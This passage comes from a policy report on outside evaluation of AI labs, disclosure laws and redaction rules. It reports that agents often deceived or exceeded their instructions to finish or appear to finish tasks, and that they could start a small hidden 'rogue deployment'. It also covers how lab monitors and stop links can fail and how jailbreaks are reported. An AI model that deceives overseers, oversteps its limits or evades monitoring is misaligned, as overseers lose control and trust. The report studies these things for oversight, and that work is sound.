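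In October 2026 METR reported a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, run by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They too found several new vulnerabilities. Small teams of outsiders found flaws at both labs within weeks, which is good evidence that the labs' own staff had missed some, though the tests can't show how many remain.

Other reviews have examined a lab's arguments instead of attacking its safeguards. In 2025, METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk and agreed with its assessment. In March 2026, it reviewed an unredacted copy of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent a revised version during the process, and METR reviewed both versions and explained to readers how its two reviews differed.

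Outside review is more convincing when the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the lab. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used, and METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions. METR, which had confidential access, made this criticism publicly and went on to review Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn.

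The broadest assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents were able to do, whether they might try to start one, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

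METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected larger and more durable ones to become much more plausible within months. METR also found that agents often acted deceptively or went beyond their instructions to finish difficult tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial tests, it knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful acts, but its quality varied. The public could not have learned most of this from the companies' own system cards, which each describe one model from one company.

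Labs may eventually need fewer outsiders to find flaws, because they can use AI to search their own safeguards, as OpenAI does when it tests its containment. These searches can run constantly without showing outsiders anything confidential. But current AI agents are poor investigators. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident, said the analysis from the researchers' agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones. And however good a lab's own software becomes, it can't replace independent judgement. Outsiders would have had little reason to be reassured if one of Anthropic's models had reviewed and approved the company's argument about automated research.

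### How far labs have carried out the embedded-evaluator pledges

Labs used to give outside evaluators much less access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, then seemed to have no special access for some time. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise.

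Anthropic had largely done this with one evaluator by mid-October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

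METR is the only evaluator with that much access. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and has been reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors may receive different materials depending on their task, including source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The programme is meant to help OpenAI meet its commitments under a voluntary accord that it and other companies signed at the White House in September.

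thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. The following table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Task | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risks | Six people with access similar to employees' |
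| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; they can freely talk only to approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; the scope of a further test of monitoring is not yet agreed |
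| Transluce at OpenAI | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Boise State Public Radio reports that if someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees don't normally need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. None of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

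thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That is a serious omission, because an assessor who studies only the model would not discover a failure of procedure like the confusion over the automatic stop in September 2026.

Apollo could still produce important evidence. OpenAI wants it to test four claims: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their controls, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. Safety cases depend on claims like these. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers should at least learn which questions Apollo could not answer.

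By December 2026, Anthropic had carried out the main part of its pledge. OpenAI had not, though it had begun four useful but limited reviews that were closer to ordinary audits than to continuing access. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House accord, which UA.News describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. That is a weaker promise than letting evaluators work inside the company like employees.

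### Leaks

Each additional person who sees a safeguard's details might leak them. The January paper warns that evaluators who can retrain models and examine classifiers will learn which weaknesses attackers could use. Evaluators might misuse this information or store it carelessly, and those who work with several labs might unintentionally pass on one lab's methods. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, labs have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at another lab at the same time.

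Attackers have already targeted at least one evaluator, METR, which disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. In the other, they systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but attackers will have more reason to try again if evaluators hold more secrets. A small evaluator may also find it harder than a large lab to defend itself against a capable intelligence service.

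Labs can reduce the risk without refusing access. They can keep the model and classifiers on their own computers, let evaluators use them through a controlled interface, record what each person does, and close the accounts when the work ends. For particularly sensitive documents, they can use an on-site reading room. According to the January paper, other industries already use many of these measures. The details evaluators need also depend on the question. For example, someone checking whether an alert reaches the right person doesn't need the classifier's weights.

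Cryptographic methods and secure hardware may eventually let an evaluator test a model without seeing it, and without the lab seeing the test. Hiding the questions is useful because a lab that knew them could train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. But according to the January paper, such tools must probably become more efficient and easier to operate before labs can rely on them at scale. They are also better suited to fixed tests than to open-ended investigations, in which a reviewer often has to look at something unexpected and ask an employee about it.

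Some precautions against leaks make a review less informative. If an OpenAI manager sits in on an interview, an engineer may hesitate to mention that people routinely ignore a certain alert. A log of which files an evaluator opened would protect the lab's secrets without making staff less candid. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that labs allow private staff interviews, and labs have good reason to combine these with strict controls on copying data.

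### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and a company will not want to invite back a critic who has embarrassed it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator and would pay directly for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead. Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess.

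Goodfire is another difficult case because it is both an assessor and a company with a product to sell, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. These commercial interests don't make Goodfire's technical work worse, and OpenAI openly says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. But the work is closer to specialist consulting than to an independent audit.

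METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free usage. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive losing any single donor. Other evaluators may not find such support. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says the field needs "a viable business model".

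An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still depends on it for access. METR was unusually frank about this in its report on the four companies. It let the companies withdraw, without any announcement, at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. It was reluctant to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. METR said it stood by its conclusions but had not designed the pilot to "provide robust accountability".

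These admissions make METR's report more credible as a description of what it found, but less useful for comparing the safety of companies. They also suggest that better funding would solve only part of the problem. Evaluators would have less reason to stay on good terms with a lab if a regulator or an independent body assigned them and guaranteed their access. The lab could still be uncooperative, but it couldn't choose different evaluators.

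Until then, readers need a way to distinguish a thorough audit from a brief one. AVERI, an auditing institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Brundage wrote with 47 co-authors, sets them out. If evaluators adopted such a scale, a lab would find it harder to present a six-week review of a few tests as a general endorsement of its safety.

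### What reviewers may publish

A reviewer who finds a serious flaw may not be allowed to reveal it. Reuters reports that in early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish, weeks after both companies had promised them editorial independence. One existing contract that Reuters saw let a lab stop evaluators from publishing confidential information without its consent. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve entire reports.

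Later terms gave evaluators more freedom to report their findings. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. At OpenAI, Apollo has agreed to publish two reports. Under terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect what they can conclude.

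Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but also from accurate claims when the employee left no written record. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that a gap exists but might not know how serious it is.

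Some redactions are reasonable, because describing the exact weakness in a working filter could help people get past it. A reviewer can usually leave out the method and still state how many weaknesses it found, how serious they are and whether the lab has repaired them. METR's accounts of its tests at Anthropic and OpenAI are good examples, though METR writes "several" and "a number of" where a count would be more informative. In the four-company report, METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A standard requirement to state how many passages the lab removed, and why, would leave less to the reviewer's judgement.

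Employees also need to know what they can safely tell reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but either way, other employees might reasonably decide to say less to reviewers.

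A clear written rule would help both sides. A lab could state which topics any employee may discuss with embedded evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. It could still discipline an employee who gave model weights or customer data to an outsider.

### Researchers without an agreement

Confidential access favours people with contacts. University researchers and independent specialists may have equally good ideas about how a safeguard could fail, but most will never sign an agreement with a lab. They usually have to work with the public version of a model, and Bommasani and colleagues found that the lab's terms of service may prohibit even that.

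Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe what happens when such a researcher tries to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak he had found in its model, and received only an automated reply. The reporting buttons in Google's products offer no way to describe how a jailbreak works. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has since become SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their ordinary programmes for reporting security flaws.

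OpenAI and Anthropic offer rewards for some kinds of jailbreak through "bug bounties". For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the lab must first accept the researcher, who then signs a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from revealing a flaw without its consent, even after the company has fixed it. Each lab also decides how serious a reported flaw is, using criteria that outsiders can't see. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not know whether the agreement permits warning the others.

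These terms go further than security requires. Publishing a working jailbreak before the lab has fixed the flaw puts people at risk, so a temporary ban makes sense, but a permanent ban on saying the flaw existed mostly protects the company's reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the lab has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected labs about the flaw.

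Anthropic has set up a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may warn other companies and publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme covers only cyber jailbreaks and doesn't pay researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its greater openness to outside pressure, since the US government had reportedly acted within days of the model's release to suspend access to it over its cyber capabilities.

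Legal protection is weaker still. Companies in other areas of computing often offer "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against people who test their systems in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not clearly cover jailbreaks, because labs often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promises apply to. Labs could fix this by extending safe harbour to anyone who reports a flaw privately, collects no more harmful material than is needed to prove it, and waits a reasonable time before publishing.

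Some labs may prefer not to know about flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who worry that a record of a reported danger could help someone who later sues the company for negligence. A lab can keep that record shorter by ignoring reports. The same incentive affects confidential reviews, which is a reason to send reports not only to the lab but also to someone outside it.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports from anyone it had vetted, judge their severity by a common standard, and warn all the affected labs and governments at the same time. Researchers could publish after the labs had had time to fix the problems. A centre at the Software Engineering Institute has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988, and in July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that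 sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process. But labs can still choose whether to take part.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a personal stake in the proposal, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for labs. But their experience makes them well placed to describe the problem. Gleave says that even FAR.AI has no guarantee that a lab will act on its findings. A clearinghouse would publish how often people find jailbreaks and how long each lab takes to fix them. The repair times would also help labs decide how much more they could safely publish.

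## What rules require labs to publish and allow them to withhold

Most reviews by outside researchers and auditors have depended on the labs' consent, which the labs could withdraw. By the end of 2026, rules in California and the European Union required labs to disclose some of their safety practices, and New York's rules were about to take effect. All of these rules let labs withhold some details.

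### The main rules compared

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Its most demanding requirements apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies ways to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so their rows in the table give only the main additions.

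The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (broadly, the risk of large-scale harm). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies can show they meet these duties by signing a Code of Practice. The White House accord has no legal force. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.

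| Rule | What the public gets | What an authority gets | Permitted redactions | Who checks them | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Regular summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Nobody in advance; the lab must explain redactions and keep the originals for five years | 1 January 2026 |
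| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Incident reports within 72 hours | – | A new state office oversees the law | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | – | – | Annual audits | Audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full framework and model reports | From the public version, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets; from the authority's, only what national security law requires | The EU's AI Office, which can compare the two versions | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
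| White House accord | No binding duty | No binding duty | Up to each company | Internal and external auditors assess safety | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The EU's AI Office is the only authority in the table that routinely receives a full text to compare with the public one. In California, the lab decides what to remove, and an official would normally see only the redacted version.

### What California's law covers

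SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework that addresses ten matters. These include how the developer applies safeguards and decides whether they are adequate, how it responds to serious incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Whenever the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include this information in a system card.

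A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though it may choose another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need them. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist could not obtain one by request.

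The office receives only a summary of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what labs must disclose about internal deployments. A lab could comply with either twenty pages on its monitoring or one paragraph.

SB 53 also leaves unclear how detailed the public framework must be. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", but requires the framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" each matter. Read strictly, the law requires a lab to publish the protocols its engineers follow, apart from any lawful redactions, but a looser reading would allow a few general paragraphs on each matter. Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail as a choice that California still has to make as it implements the law.

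The penalties give labs a reason to read the rules loosely and publish vague commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, a lab can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a lab promises to investigate every alert within 30 minutes and takes 40, it has plainly broken its promise. The state would have much more trouble proving a violation if the lab had promised only a "timely" investigation.

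Labs' safety frameworks were already vague before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many companies could have been more specific by following existing examples. The scores measure only written commitments, and a lab may do more in practice than it promises.

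SB 53 makes it harder for developers to weaken a commitment quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found that some commitments became weaker without a clear explanation.

A lab may redact a published document only where "necessary" on one of the grounds in the table. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lab that redacted every failed test and left the successful ones might therefore break the law, even if each redaction had a plausible ground.

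Trade secrecy is probably the easiest ground to claim. A lab that cites cybersecurity has to explain how the information could help an attacker, but almost any unpublished technical method may have commercial value. SB 53 doesn't require the lab to weigh that value against the public's interest in knowing whether a safeguard works. The five-year record would help the state if it later sued the lab, but it does little to help anyone judge the redactions now.

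### SB 53 and the invented monitor

The invented lab's monitor shows how much SB 53 lets a lab withhold. Suppose the lab is a large developer and its software-writing agents pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A court might disagree with the following reading of the statute.

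| Level of detail | Must the lab publish it? | If it is in a published document, could the lab redact it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the lab monitors its agents and people review alerts | Probably, in general terms, because the framework must address models that get around oversight | Hard to justify, because it tells attackers very little |
| Connections: how an alert reaches an engineer and the stop service | Only on the strict reading | Some of it, such as how the classifier selects sessions; the general route from alert to shutdown would be harder to justify |
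| Settings: the share of sessions passed on, the number of engineers, the time per alert | Probably not | Most of it, because an attacker could use it to avoid or overload the monitor |
| Artefacts: code, weights, instructions and staged sessions | No | Yes, as trade secrets or for security |

The lab could therefore legally withhold the settings and artefacts and, on the loose reading, the connections too. The public would be entitled to little more than the first row.

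The lab would also avoid several duties by leaving a detail out instead of redacting it. If it blacked out a paragraph about its engineers' workload, for example, it would have to describe the redaction, justify it and keep the original. A vague framework with no redactions can therefore look more open than a detailed one with many. California could reduce this problem by specifying the minimum that every framework must contain. If every framework had to explain how an alert leads to a shutdown, a lab that wanted to keep the explanation secret would have to redact it openly.

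SB 53 also would not reliably reveal that the monitor had stopped working well. In the earlier example, the agents' work tripled and most alerts went unread. The lab's framework would still be accurate, so the lab would have no change to publish. The Office of Emergency Services would learn of the problem only if the lab's risk assessment covered the engineers' workload and the lab mentioned the problem in the summary.

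Incident reporting might not reveal a broken connection either. Labs must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the term covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI probably didn't have to report the failure of its automatic stop in September 2026, unless the model had deceived its staff in that way.

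### What the EU's AI Office receives

A company that signs the EU Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a report on each model that describes the safeguards and their limitations, justifies judging the remaining risk acceptable, and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Companies normally submit the report by the time they put the model on the European market. They must also describe how the model is used, including its use in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" (quoted in Charnock et al.).

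The reports have to stay reasonably current. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to check at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It has also committed to revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or new integrations increase the risk.

The AI Act also lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, request more information and conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access that may extend to source code. Officials could therefore obtain details at all four levels if they needed them to check compliance, but they would have to know what to ask for.

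Complying with these rules doesn't show that a model is safe. METR (2025) wrote a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU Code's safety chapter and partly on SB 53, and warned users that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could fill in the template with excellent safeguards, so the warning doesn't prove that the rules are too weak. But a company with poor safeguards could use the same headings.

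### Whether any rule requires a full design

No rule in the table expressly requires a lab to give anyone a safety design with all four parts. The EU Code comes closest. Under it, the AI Office should receive the components and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, but it might not learn how the components connect or which one takes over after a failure.

Suppose the invented lab submits a description of its monitor to the AI Office, covering the classifier, the larger model and the engineer. The lab admits that the monitor may miss an agent that hides its intentions, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. A reader could find this convincing without learning that nobody had tested the link between the engineer and the stop service. The lab might have left the link out because its staff assumed it worked, as OpenAI's staff did in September.

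SB 53 requires less disclosure of the argument that a lab's safeguards are sufficient. A lab must describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't have to publish its full reasoning for a particular model. An auditor under the Illinois law may see more of a lab's system than the public does, but how much this helps will depend on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who only compares the lab's conduct with its framework could miss a connection that the framework never mentions.

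The UK's rules have more basic gaps, which according to *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) include a lack of legal powers to access models, of independent verification of safety claims, and of controls on internal deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute may know more about some labs' classifiers than any regulator does, but it depends on the labs' agreement for access.

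Several governments were considering stronger rules at the end of 2026. On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would also have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. To verify such a procedure properly, an inspector would have to trace it from the shutdown order to the moment the model stopped, which could have exposed OpenAI's missing link. Newsom had recently signed two bills that support this kind of checking. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

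Australia's government announced in November that it would require frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement came without a draft law or start date. The same month, the French presidency said that seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed a text under which non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

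A federal law could also replace some state rules. Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would require large developers to publish safety plans and undergo regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators would have to warn the department of certain imminent risks within 72 hours, which many of the labs' existing contracts with evaluators may not require. But a weaker federal disclosure rule could leave the public with less information than California now requires labs to publish.

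### The labs' own redaction rules

Labs also set their own terms for what they withhold. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish test results for major releases and, for models above its "High" danger threshold, information about the safeguards. It allowed itself to redact or summarise both where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety.

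This clause gives OpenAI more freedom than SB 53 does. Its reasons for withholding information are only examples, so the company could add others, whereas SB 53 gives a complete list of grounds. The clause also lets OpenAI summarise, which usually makes omissions harder to spot than redactions. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate sections on reporting about models and reporting incidents outside the company. No OpenAI policy can excuse the company from California's duties to justify redactions and keep the originals. The clause therefore matters most for documents that no law requires, such as the company's November account of how it manages risk.

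Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports with some redactions. Outside reviewers sometimes receive a copy with few or no redactions. METR has reviewed such copies and can publicly dispute a redaction.

Under that arrangement, an outsider compares the public report with the original and can object, a check that SB 53 lacks. The outsider doesn't have to publish the missing passage, so the check adds little risk for a working safeguard. But Anthropic can change its policy, as labs have often done with other promises. Lawmakers could make the protection more durable by requiring an independent reader to certify that a lab's redactions don't change what the public would conclude.

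### When the duty should apply

The value of a disclosure also depends on when a lab has to make it. Lawmakers could require disclosure when a model is released to the public, when the company first uses it internally, or on fixed dates. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants labs to disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them, so that society has longer to prepare.

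In an invented example, a lab starts using a model internally on 1 February, discovers a dangerous new ability on 10 February and releases the model on 1 July.

| What triggers the report | When it is due | Days of internal use before then |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | 1 February | 0 |
| Discovery of the ability | 10 February | 9 |
| End of the quarter | 31 March | 58 |
| Public release | 1 July | 150 |

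Release is the easiest of these events for a regulator to identify, and labs already prepare system cards for it. A bill by US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler uses this trigger. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that before releasing a model, developers would give the National Security Agency access to it and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This prevents officials from delaying a release indefinitely, but a dangerous model could be released because the agency was too overworked to finish evaluating it.

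By the time of release, a lab's staff and agents may have used the model for months with access to sensitive systems, and an attacker may have stolen it. A duty to report at release also doesn't cover models that are never released. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its poor results on alignment tests, so under such a rule the company would not have had to report on the model, even though those results gave outsiders particular reason to ask about it. SB 53 partly covers this case through its summaries on internal use.

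A release deadline can also make the report worse. Once a launch date is set, an unfinished safety document delays revenue, so the people writing it come under pressure to finish quickly. They may complete the required sections when they should be investigating an odd test result.

Requiring evaluations before internal deployment would let outsiders examine models earlier. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations urged the US Senate to require independent evaluations, and called for models to be examined more before both internal and external deployment. Dario Amodei made a similar proposal in November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), he wants companies to complete risk assessments before they train or internally deploy advanced models. He also suggested that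 companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor, which would give evaluators time to study it before one of its riskiest uses.

Internal deployment has no obvious starting point. Engineers may try unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and each new version may be slightly more capable than the last. Requiring a full report for every version would put staff through the same rush many times a year, but a report on only the first version would soon be out of date. Labs would also resist publishing details of models they had not announced, though this objection is weaker for confidential reports.

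A fixed calendar avoids both problems, because the report is due whether or not the lab is about to launch anything, and it covers whatever models the lab is using by then. However, it delays information about new models. With quarterly reports, a model that the lab starts using at a random time runs for about six weeks on average, and up to three months, before its first report is due. Until then, outsiders have to rely on what they know about earlier models. This is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last and the lab's safeguards are stronger than they currently need to be. If AI begins to speed up its own development, three months could be too long.

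These triggers suit different documents, so lawmakers can use more than one. A lab could send a regulator a short confidential notice when it first gives a model broad internal access, since it already knows by then which safeguards are running and who can use the model. It could make the full argument that its safeguards are sufficient on a fixed schedule, away from the pressure of a launch. It could publish a summary at release, when people outside the company start to use the model.

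### A proposal for federal examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that circulated in Washington in November, would largely avoid the question of timing by putting government examiners inside the labs. It is unsigned and names no organisation or politician as its source, so readers can't tell whose interests it might serve or how much support it has.

Under the proposal, US agencies would create a common scale of AI hazards covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require specific safeguards, much as biosafety rules require stricter precautions for more dangerous germs. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

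A team of federal examiners would then work inside each company that develops the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models and review safeguards as the company built each model. The proposal compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would consider only national security, not business decisions or content moderation.

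Examiners with this access could see far more than a written report contains. They could watch a monitor raise an alert, follow that alert to the engineer and check that the agents stopped. If the monitor changed the next week, they could check again. A government team would also depend less on the lab's goodwill than METR or Apollo Research does, because the lab would not choose the team.

However, the proposal doesn't require the lab to write down a full design. Examiners with access to every component could still spend months working out how the components fit together, especially if no single employee understood the whole system. Requiring the lab to write a full design and keep it current would speed up their work. Examiners could also compare the document with the running system, and a difference between the two might be the first sign of a fault.

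The hazard scale would list the safeguards required at each level, which would tell the public what every lab must have without revealing any one lab's settings. But it has a related limitation, because a lab could install all the safeguards and connect them badly. The scale could also become outdated, because AI labs deliberately make each year's models more capable than the last. Laboratories don't do this with germs, though germs may mutate. Examiners would need the authority to demand more than the scale requires when a new model makes an old safeguard ineffective.

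The public would gain less than the government. The agencies would publish the scale, but the proposal doesn't provide for publishing examiners' findings about individual companies. Bank examiners often keep their findings confidential because news of a weakness could cause a run on the bank. News of an unrepaired gap in a monitor could similarly attract attackers. Secrecy is much less justified once the gap is repaired, but without a duty to publish then, the public might never learn that it had existed.

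## The proposal to make nearly all frontier research public

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal in the form of a scenario where anyone can examine nearly all the code, experiments and documents behind frontier models. Under federal examination, by contrast, examiners would see inside the labs but the public would learn little of what they found. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *Plan A* would also slow research and spread power across more companies and countries, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040. In the scenario it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

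This is the broadest proposal for openness. It covers much more than safety documents, so a lab would have to reveal how it trains its models as well as how it controls them.

### The agreement it depends on

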